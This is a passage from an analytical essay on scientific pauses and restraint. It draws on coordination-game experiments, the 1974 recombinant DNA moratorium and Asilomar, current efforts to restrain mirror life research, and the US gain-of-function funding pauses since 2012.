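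In the chip game, a generous member can make up for a selfish one, but in a pause on dangerous experiments, one laboratory that goes ahead may be enough to cause the accident. Weber (2006) used a game with this weak-link structure in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on that number and the lowest number in the group. Each player earns $0.90 if everyone picks 7 and $0.30 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 loses $0.30. This is an assurance game, so the only obstacle to everyone picking 7 is doubt about what the others will do.

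Doubt is a serious obstacle in large groups. In the earlier experiments that Weber collects, 86 percent of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth round, while every group of eight or more included someone who picked 1. The same happened in Weber's own five 12-player control groups over 12 rounds. Repetition alone made coordination worse, because each bad round gave the players more reason to expect another.

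Weber then started with pairs and added players, nearly always one at a time, until the group had 12. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached full size and two held at 5 and 3, but four fell to 1 before reaching full size or soon afterwards. In three further sessions, the newcomers did not know the group's history, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. The advantage over the control groups is only weakly significant if each group counts as one observation (*p* ≈ 0.1, one-tailed).

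This is the best experimental evidence that restraint can spread beyond the first group, and that spread depends on newcomers being able to see that the founders held back. Groups can also learn the wrong lesson. Members of one group noticed that the lowest number fell by one whenever somebody joined, and several began to lower their own choices in anticipation.

Other experiments have had more success by letting players choose whom they play with. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave groups or merge them, and large groups with efficient outcomes emerged in most communities. In experiments by the economist Riedl and co-authors, players who picked high numbers excluded those who picked low ones, who then learned to pick higher numbers. Exclusion works less well against a laboratory that can still cause the accident from outside the group.

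Players in Weber's game had reason to fear each other's choices but no temptation to cheat. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested whether people who have learned to cooperate keep doing so when cheating would earn them more. At Harvard, 96 people first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In half of the sessions, each game had a seven in eight chance of continuing after every round, which made cooperation worthwhile. In the other half, the chance was one in eight and the reward for cheating was higher, so most players learned to cheat. Everyone then played anonymous one-off games in which they earned nothing by being generous.

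On average, players from the cooperative setting gave a passive stranger 22.7 percent of their money, and the others gave 9.5 percent. The gap was similar in an online version with 237 Americans (27.4 against 16.5 percent), even though the recipients had taken no part in the first stage. In another experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards somebody else. This matters because restraint often depends on third parties who will make an effort to respond to a breach.

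There are reasons not to read too much into these gaps. The main experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so the difference might come partly or wholly from bad experience making people meaner. The effect was also concentrated among people who tend to answer by intuition. The 31 participants who solved all three trick questions in a common test of reflective thinking showed no significant effect, and a government or company deciding whether to break a pause will probably reflect at length, with lawyers present. It will also be deciding years after the last pause, whereas the participants moved to the second stage straight after the first.

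Emergency exercises resemble a rehearsed pause more closely than these games do, but their value is hard to measure. An exercise can make people more confident without making them any better in an emergency, and researchers cannot distinguish confidence from ability with a questionnaire afterwards. They would have to compare how trained and untrained organisations perform in real emergencies. Even then, the organisations that train most may have been better prepared to begin with.

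In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 chip game experiment, all the students played five practice rounds in changing groups, and their practice contributions did not significantly predict their contributions when money was at stake. This weakly suggests that a good performance in an exercise is poor evidence of restraint in a crisis. It does not show that practice was useless, since everybody practised. Promises that people renew along the way may be more informative. In the 750-person experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, pledges from the middle of the game predicted total contributions, while those from the start did not.

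### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next one

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. The share varies from place to place, which lets researchers look for a cry-wolf effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found one in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared areas with different false-alarm rates in a regression model of casualties from 1986 onwards. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with an above-average rate of false alarms. By then forecasters had raised the threshold for issuing warnings, which led to fewer false alarms but also more missed storms and less time to take cover.

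Lim and colleagues did not find the same effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents did not know the rate and generally overestimated how accurate warnings were. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

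Deaths and injuries are more objective evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for the differences it includes. The surveys cast doubt on the most obvious mechanism, in which residents keep a rough count of false alarms and adjust their trust to match, but they do not rule out a subtler one. A cry-wolf effect therefore seems possible, but it seems that false alarms do not reliably destroy trust.

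It is also unclear whether the tornado results understate or overstate how much credibility is lost when a moratorium turns out to be a false alarm. A false tornado warning may send a family to the basement for half an hour, while a false alarm about a technology can mean that a scientist loses years of work and a company loses a great deal of money. The next pause will often depend on the cooperation of the same people, and unlike the surveyed residents, they will remember exactly what happened. Residents also keep seeing real tornadoes, which confirm that the warnings are worth having, whereas a moratorium may come once in a generation, with no disaster in between to restore trust. These differences suggest that the loss of credibility could be larger among scientists and companies than among the public. But scientists who paused because they did not know the risk have less to retract than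 a forecaster who predicted a tornado.

### What values the evidence allows

The practice gain is probably positive when a pause succeeds and later participants can see that it did. In the fourth round at full size, five of Weber's nine informed groups were above the lowest level, compared with one of the five control groups, a difference of 36 percentage points. Peysakhovich and Rand's gaps in giving were 11 to 13 points. Neither figure measures a change in the chance that laboratories or states will restrain themselves, and both come from people who had just finished practising. For different people facing much larger temptations years later, a gain of a few percentage points seems a more reasonable guess, and zero is quite possible. The 5-point gain assumed in the formula is therefore plausible but has no direct support.

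The credibility loss could also be anywhere from zero to several points, since the tornado studies have conflicting results on whether it exists and none measures it on this scale. It could be large enough to cancel the practice gain.

Practice may also reduce cooperation. Weber's control groups practiced a lot but learned to expect failure, and the Harvard players who had learned to cheat gave less than half as much as the others. A pause that visibly collapses may leave its participants less willing to trust one another than if they had never tried, whether or not the danger was real. Not knowing where the danger begins makes such a collapse more likely, because each participant has a reason to think its own breach will not matter.

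## Case history: recombinant DNA, from the 1974 pause to mirror life

In 1974 molecular biologists put off some of their most promising experiments for seven months without knowing whether they were dangerous, and by most accounts everyone complied. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, by contrast, groups that knew there was a danger but not where it began almost always failed to hold back. Scientists who propose a pause today often cite the 1974 one. It is also the best-known case of a pause that led to lasting institutions even though the feared danger turned out to be mostly imaginary.

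### Splicing genes

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. An enzyme cuts each piece at a particular sequence, the cut ends stick together, and a bacterium that takes in the hybrid copies it whenever it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues made the first such hybrid in 1972 from bacterial genes and SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Their method was laborious, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Within about a year, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a much simpler one, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

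The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Biologists therefore worried that a technician might swallow a few cells carrying genes from a cancer virus, and that those cells might then spread from person to person. They also worried about bacteria that made toxins or resisted antibiotics. Berg himself had planned to put SV40 into *E. coli*, but backed away in 1971 after the cancer researcher Robert Pollack objected.

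In the summer of 1973, scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting, agreed that the problem needed attention. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that the hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* reports that the academy then asked Berg to head a study group. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter in three leading journals. They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might produce toxic, cancer-causing or newly antibiotic-resistant organisms. They also announced a meeting for early 1975 to decide what to do next. Watson had suggested the meeting, partly to keep the delay short.

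Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. That is the organisers' own verdict, and nobody inspected laboratories, but there are reasons to believe it. Few groups yet had the skills, and many of those that wanted to start had to ask for materials. Berg kept getting calls from people who asked for them and described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". Cohen sent out the ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria only to people who promised not to do the riskiest work with it. An academic who cheated would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. In terms of the repeated game, the lag before detection was short even though nobody had set up monitoring.

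None of this would have exposed a secret weapons laboratory. At about this time, the Soviet Union was setting up a programme to use genetic engineering for germ warfare, so "universal" compliance can only mean compliance by scientists who worked in the open.

The unknown threshold probably did less harm than in the chip game, because biologists who put off a dangerous experiment were protecting themselves and a few colleagues, the people most exposed to it. The pause also covered only a few kinds of experiment, and everyone knew that a meeting would review it within months. Most biologists gave up nothing they could have done that winter, although David Baltimore, another signatory, set aside planned studies of polio virus, and the leading laboratories gave up part of their head start.

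### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some lawyers, officials and reporters also attended. Watson now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. The others could not agree on which experiments were safe, because they had almost no data. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if somebody got hurt, and Berg later recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked through much of the night on a proposal, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning.

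The organisers proposed to resume the research under four levels of precaution. Putting frog genes into a bacterium needed relatively little precaution, while putting cancer genes into a human virus needed a great deal. Precautions could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. They also asked for continuous review, so that others could tighten or loosen the rules as evidence came in.

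The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, had formed a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in response to the 1974 letter. The committee adopted interim rules the day after Asilomar, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that wanted NIH money had to set up local biosafety committees to check proposed experiments. From 1978, at least a fifth of each local committee's members had to come from outside the institution. NIH could withdraw funding from those who broke the rules.

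By then scientists no longer controlled the debate. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Mayor Al Vellucci asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". In July 1976, after a hearing, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. A review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA.

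This second pause receives much less attention than the first, but in one respect it did more to build capacity for restraint. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, while the Cambridge ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies. Biotechnology companies still moved there soon afterward, perhaps because they preferred settled rules to another fight with the council.

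Members of Congress wanted national legislation too. Distillations counts 16 bills by 1978, none of which passed. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created an 11-member commission with a majority of non-scientists to license laboratories. Berg, who had initiated the 1974 pause, spent much of his time arguing against such bills and complained that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

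### How the danger shrank

Several kinds of evidence reduced the fear. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. To test whether the feared accident could happen, NIH scientists then put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, and the spliced DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. Meanwhile, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so an animal gene moved into a bacterium would often do nothing. They also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, which made combining DNA from different species in the laboratory seem less novel.

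In February 1978 Berg drafted a successor to the 1974 letter, noting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. He never published it, because Kennedy dropped the bill and the pressure eased. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations says the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but they remained a condition of NIH funding, and the local committees continued to meet.

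Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that millions of experiments had taken place without incident and that the "overwhelming assessment" favoured those who had seen no risk at all. They had every reason to want this to be true, but nobody has documented a public health disaster that contradicts them. The 1974 letter was a false alarm about gene splicing in general, but a small part of its warning still looks sensible. Under the NIH guidelines, scientists still need special approval to clone genes for the deadliest toxins, or to give a germ resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it, and the letter covered both kinds of experiment.

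Participants disagreed about whether they should have raised the alarm. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it with the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Berg declined to answer when asked on television in 1977 whether he would do it again. He became prouder of Asilomar with age, and eventually said of the organisers, "We bungled things. But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thought things would have been much worse if they had done nothing.

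Watson illustrates the credibility loss, *d* in the formula for the value of a pause. He was an insider who had signed the letter, but he resented its consequences within a year or so and remained scornful of the warning. The 1974 pause was not the last voluntary one in biology, though it could easily have been if most of the profession had reacted as he did. Scientists asked for more conferences like Asilomar so often that Berg felt obliged to explain why the format would not work for everything. But asking for a conference is easy, so these requests are better evidence of Asilomar's reputation than of anyone's willingness to stop work.

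### What the committees could do

By 1980 the pause had produced an oversight body with real authority, but that authority depended on federal funding. That year, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval of the university's review committee. NIH found that Cline had broken its rules and took away some of his grants. NIH could have done very little if he had worked for a company with no federal funding.

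The local committees clearly improved *sight*, because scientists now had to register many experiments before starting them. But the committees relied on researchers to describe their own work, and NIH relied on institutions to report problems. In 1999, 23 years after the guidelines appeared, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then discovered that researchers using similar viruses had recorded 691 serious adverse events but had promptly reported only 39 of them to the agency.

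The pause did best on *limits*. Within eight months its organisers had replaced a request to hold off with a graded list of what scientists could do and under what conditions. Berg and Singer contrast this with environmental rules, which governments often impose only after something has gone wrong and then keep after the risk has proved minimal. The guidelines started strict and became looser as evidence accumulated. This helps later restraint because biologists learned that they could accept strict rules without being stuck with them.

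The *reach* of these controls was uneven. Other countries adopted comparable guidelines, and Britain went further by creating an advisory group that included trade unionists and making notification a legal duty in 1978. In the United States, NIH invited private firms to comply voluntarily, and many did, partly because courts and investors would have asked why they had not. From 1986, the agencies that regulate food, drugs, pesticides and crops divided responsibility for the industry's products, but no general law covered experiments in private laboratories. The Soviet weapons programme also grew for years without the oversight committees knowing about it.

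Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting new genes into a patient's cells, was the first serious occasion to reuse the committee for something it had not been set up to review. After the Cline affair and a presidential commission's report in 1982, the committee brought in lawyers and ethicists, published a list of questions that researchers would have to answer in every proposal, and debated the proposals in public. Scientists began the first approved treatment trial in 1990, a decade after Cline's attempt. The committee also announced that, for the time being, it would not consider proposals to change genes that patients pass on to their children, and NIH has kept that position since.

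This is better evidence of lasting capacity than the many conferences named after Asilomar. The same committee, under the same guidelines, dealt with a different danger, and researchers who badly wanted to go ahead waited for its approval. But nearly all of those researchers depended on NIH money, so the case doesn't test coordinated restraint among rivals who can ignore one another.

In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained sole authority to approve or reject gene therapy trials, though the committee kept discussing novel proposals in public. In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, ended its review of individual trials, and gave it a broader remit to advise on emerging technologies. NIH had a reasonable case, because the FDA was already reviewing the same trials and researchers complained about the duplication. But the FDA does most of this review in confidence, so the United States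 lost a place where outsiders could watch experts debate whether a trial should go ahead.

The local committees kept operating after the national committee lost its review powers. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to publish their biosafety committees' minutes. Later that year it began an initiative to modernise the whole biosafety system, on the grounds that biology has changed since officials designed it in the 1970s. NIH began this work while scientists were asking governments to restrain a new kind of organism.

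### The case against Asilomar

At the 1975 meeting Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were "not competent" to weigh the risks and benefits of their experiments, because that was a decision for society. Scholars have since developed this remark into a broad critique. They include Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, and Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study how democracies govern science. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) brings together much of their case.

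The organisers built the agenda around the question of how to do the experiments without letting anything escape from the laboratory. Molecular biologists were obviously the right people to answer that question, so by choosing it the organisers also chose who would decide. Berg and Singer confirm that the organisers deliberately left out whether anyone should alter human genes, who would own the results, and what a government might do with the technique in a weapons programme. Some molecular biologists did have such worries. Janet Mertz, the student in Berg's laboratory who was to carry out the SV40 experiment, feared that success could be a step towards eugenics.

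Critics can also cite later events. The Soviet Union used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the company doubled in value when it went public in 1980, so some of the people best placed to judge the technique soon had a large financial stake in it. In the 1990s, safety assurances did not settle the dispute over genetically modified food, because many opponents cared about who controlled farming. In 2000 Capron organised a follow-up meeting that included many of the original organisers, and participants agreed that the old model no longer fitted.

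The critique's most damaging point for restraint capacity concerns the lesson scientists learned. Berg and Singer list avoiding "restrictive national legislation" among the benefits of acting early. If that is the purpose of a pause, scientists will call one when legislators take an interest and end it when legislators lose interest. Each successful pause then makes the public more dependent on the judgement of the people it may one day need to restrain. Blue and Hogan adopt Hurlbut's phrase that the model "gets democracy wrong", because citizens can react to a technology only after its developers have decided what there is to worry about.

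Berg answered some of this in 2004 in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. The organisers had three days, and people wanted to start one set of experiments at once. Gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, and the organisers expected others to take up those questions when they became pressing. More than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who were free to report the quarrels, so the deliberations were not secret. In Berg's view, the public trusted the outcome because the scientists had raised the alarm against their own interests. He also thought the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Everyone at Asilomar wanted the research to continue, so they had a reason to compromise. He expected a conference on questions such as the moral status of an embryo to end in "acrimony and policy stagnation", because the participants would have no such reason.

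Berg's defence of the narrow agenda is persuasive on ethics, because the critics have not shown that a broader meeting in 1975 would have agreed on anything. It is weaker on misuse, because the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and biologists could have explained better than anyone why gene splicing made that a problem. Still, the treaty came into force a month after Asilomar, so the participants might reasonably have thought that diplomats were dealing with misuse.

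The Cambridge review board offers some evidence of what the public would have decided. Its members knew little about molecular biology at the start, heard both sides, and reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, adding a few precautions. So the fear that public involvement would lead to prohibition was exaggerated, at least in Cambridge. The result also suggests that a more democratic process would not have changed the laboratory rules much. It does not answer the critics' main complaint, because the city, too, had limited the board to health and safety.

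It is harder to say whether the bills' failure was good for later restraint. Kennedy's commission could have licensed private laboratories and would not have depended on NIH grants, so it would have had more authority and wider reach. But Congress would have been legislating against a danger that mostly did not exist. Strict statutory limits might have stayed in force long after the evidence had changed, giving biologists a much stronger reason than Watson's to refuse the next pause.

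### Mirror life

Fifty years later, biologists again warned against work that some of them had hoped to do. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why this could be catastrophic. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. Both might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Most antibiotics would not work either.

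Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a separate 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the group asked funders not to support research aimed at mirror life and asked scientists to pause it. JCVI, the institute where one of the lead authors works, notes that creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for several of the group.

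| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| **When the feared work would be possible** | At once | In about 10 to 30 years |
| **What scientists gave up** | Experiments they were ready to start | A distant goal with few foreseeable benefits |
| **What would end the restraint** | A review at a meeting within months | Convincing evidence that mirror organisms would be safe |
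| **Deliberate misuse** | Left off the agenda | Central to the warning |
| **First official rules** | The day after Asilomar | Some funders' policies, but no binding international rule |

The warning appeared shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, which scientists, historians and others marked in February 2025 with a conference at the same site. Its organisers had evidently listened to the critics, because they included sessions on weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of organisms into the environment. Writing in Think Global Health, two of the warning's 38 authors report that after a meeting there on mirror life, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment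 (2025) counts hundreds of supporters for some form of governance.

Some restraint is already in place. The two authors knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life in the long term, and believed that all research with that goal had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the EU, the United States and China had all previously funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, and that Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse.

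International bodies have mostly given advice. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that mirror life could be catastrophic for humanity, and United Nations University relays the Board's call for policy well before the technology is feasible. WHO recommends that governments use its existing voluntary framework for risky biological research. In October 2026 the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism listed mirror life as a long-term issue but said the time to discuss stopping points is "now". The Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group that is drafting recommendations for governments. Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* names its four chairs, who include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. If the chairs agree, they will have reached further across geopolitical lines than the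 scientists of 1975 did. In November 2026, though, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging.

This restraint has little depth so far by Downs and colleagues' measure. WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without them. A scientist who renounces mirror life is mostly giving up something that would not have happened this decade. The near-unanimity is therefore less impressive than it looks, though the authors who abandoned a personal ambition did sacrifice something.

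The harder decisions concern research that has other uses. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs, and nearly everyone wants that research to continue. A mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that builds proteins in cells, could make them much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. WHO notes that some scientists regard building one as a red line. Others disagree, and *Nature* published a debate about it in September 2025, just before the Manchester meeting, according to *Mirror Life* (2025). At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework. Nobody knows which step would make mirror life easy to create, so Barrett and Dannenberg's results favour this approach,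 but somebody would have to enforce the lines.

The 1975 model also fits mirror life least well on enforcement. The recombinant DNA committees could discover a breach, punish it and carry on, but one successful breach with mirror life might be irreversible. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that rules for other dangerous technologies are backed by a second layer of protection that limits the damage when someone breaks them, and that mirror life may have no such layer. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a breach while it was still being prepared. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help in an outbreak but might come too late to prevent one. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares four technologies,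 including genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls tend to focus on physical assets. For mirror life, the asset to control might be the specialised building blocks, much as it was Cohen's ring of DNA in 1974.

### What came from 1975

The people restraining mirror life inherited a procedure from the recombinant DNA pause. Scientists publish a warning in a leading journal, ask colleagues to hold off, and call a meeting, as they did at Asilomar. Not having to invent or defend this procedure probably saved time. They also inherited the profession of biosafety officer. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting on mirror life that Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held in Washington in October 2025. Biosafety officers were among the more than 125 people there, and many of these officers owe their jobs to the committees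 that NIH required in 1976.

The scientists who raised the alarm about mirror life inherited much less authority. The NIH guidelines cover synthetic DNA only if it can pair with natural DNA, and mirror DNA generally cannot, so the mirror molecules that chemists make today probably fall outside them. The national committee that might once have debated the question in public no longer reviews experiments. So the scientists had to set up a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with the group behind the 2024 warning. The fund asked the National Academies to hold a workshop, helped to pay for the Washington meeting and provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. The people who raised the alarm therefore also finance and organise most of the discussion about what to do, a pattern Krimsky and Hurlbut would recognise. Unlike their predecessors, though, they are asking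 for legislation. Two contributors to Think Global Health write that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", which Berg, who was fighting off bills in 1977, would hardly have said.

No one can measure how much of the restraint itself came from 1975. The 2012 pause on H5N1 bird flu research suggests that biologists had kept the habit of pausing risky research, but people who think an organism might kill most of the life around them don't need a precedent to avoid making it. A better test will come if a company can make a mirror ribosome, wants to use it to make a profitable drug, and has to decide whether a statement signed at Asilomar applies to it.

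## Case history: gain-of-function research since 2012

In January 2012 influenza researchers paused some of their own experiments on bird flu. The US government imposed two further pauses on overlapping work, in October 2014 and May 2025. Comparing three pauses in one field over 13 years can show what scientists and officials retained from each pause when they began the next.

### The research and its disputed risk

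CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes gain-of-function research as the study of germs or toxins that scientists have altered to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Its supporters hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines in advance. The term is vague, since making a harmless vaccine strain grow faster also gives it a new function. Critics mostly worry about the small part of the field in which an experiment might enable a germ to cause a pandemic. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the term's vagueness is why the 2024 US rules referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential".

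Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used past accident rates in high-containment laboratories to estimate that accidents at one laboratory working on a deadly, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic once every 1,000 to 10,000 years on average. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch half of the bird flu experiments, replied that with his own laboratory's precautions an accident of this kind should happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides disagree mainly about whether accident rates at other laboratories apply to the best ones, and about how much protection several precautions give together if one mistake could defeat more than one of them.

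Biologists in the 1970s could feed spliced bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill, but nobody can test how an enhanced flu virus would spread among people. Even if the higher estimate of the risk is right, several hundred laboratory-years would probably pass without a pandemic, so a clean record would not settle the matter either. As a result, fears about this research have not been confirmed, but they have not faded the way fears about recombinant DNA did.

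### The 2012 pledge

In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. American and Dutch officials tried to limit what the teams could publish, but both papers appeared in 2012. Some critics feared that terrorists would copy the work. Others thought an accident would be so dangerous that nobody should have done the research.

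In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers pledged to stop such experiments for 60 days, and in March they extended the pause indefinitely. Scientists and officials discussed the risks at several meetings, including a two-day workshop at NIH in December, and WHO issued safety guidance. In January 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. Herzog and Parson observe that most countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted any, and that nobody had finished a risk assessment that NIH had called for. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two policy documents in February. One was a framework for deciding whether to fund H5N1 experiments, under which the health department would review the riskiest proposals itself instead of leaving them to NIH.

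The pledge had some depth, because its signatories gave up about a year of experiments they wanted to do. But their first stated aim was "to provide time to explain the public health benefits of this work", and they had not set out to ask whether they should do it. One participant later said that the public had needed "reassurance and justification". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained in *Nature* that many of his colleagues had spent the time on "self-justification" when they should have been listening. Only one meeting included a wider range of people. At that meeting, a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, said that lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

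Herzog and Parson largely agree with the critics. In their view, the researchers saw unfounded fear as the main problem and used the pause to instruct the public while keeping control. This judgment is somewhat harsh, since the researchers also asked governments to review their policies and made resumption depend on national guidelines. Governments then took more than a year and produced very little. Still, if the researchers hoped to keep outsiders from imposing a stricter pause, they succeeded for only 21 months.

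### The 2014 funding pause

On 24 September 2014 the US government issued a final policy on "dual-use" research, whose results could also be used to cause harm. The policy applied to 15 germs and toxins. The Associated Press's *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the list left out the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Within a month, officials had decided that they needed another set of rules with a different scope. On 17 October the White House announced a pause in federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked privately funded scientists to stop too.

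Federal officials acted after a summer of accidents at government laboratories that were supposed to be among the safest in the country. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the same agency shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents was a gain-of-function experiment, but they made the 2012 reassurances about laboratory safety harder to believe.

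The pause stopped 21 projects by NIH's count. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, after researchers objected that the pause was holding up work on seasonal flu vaccines and on an ongoing MERS epidemic.

Officials expected to need about a year to assess the risks and write a policy, but they took more than three. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a risk and benefit assessment of about a thousand pages. Data on laboratory accidents were too poor to support trustworthy absolute probabilities, so the assessment mostly compared experiments with one another. Officials could use it to rank the risks but not to judge how large they were. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that had advised the government since the mid-2000s, concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra review.

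In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing that small share, and NIH lifted the pause. In an article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experts Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz found the framework's principles reasonable but its review process too weak. By 2022 the department's committee had reviewed only three projects. The committee saw only what funding agencies referred to it and said little in public, so outsiders could not tell whether scientists were proposing few risky experiments or the agencies were missing them.

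EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had an NIH grant for research that included altering bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover this work, an exclusion that later became notorious.

### Rules replaced before they took effect

The biosecurity board proposed broader rules in 2022. Earlier reviews had concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. The board wanted to include less lethal ones because COVID-19 had shown how much damage a very contagious virus can do even with a low death rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that brought more studies under special review but was narrower than a version officials had floated the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024).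 Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would tell the public so little about the risky work.

Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". An NIH notice of June 2025, which the University of Maine reproduces, ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was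 in place.

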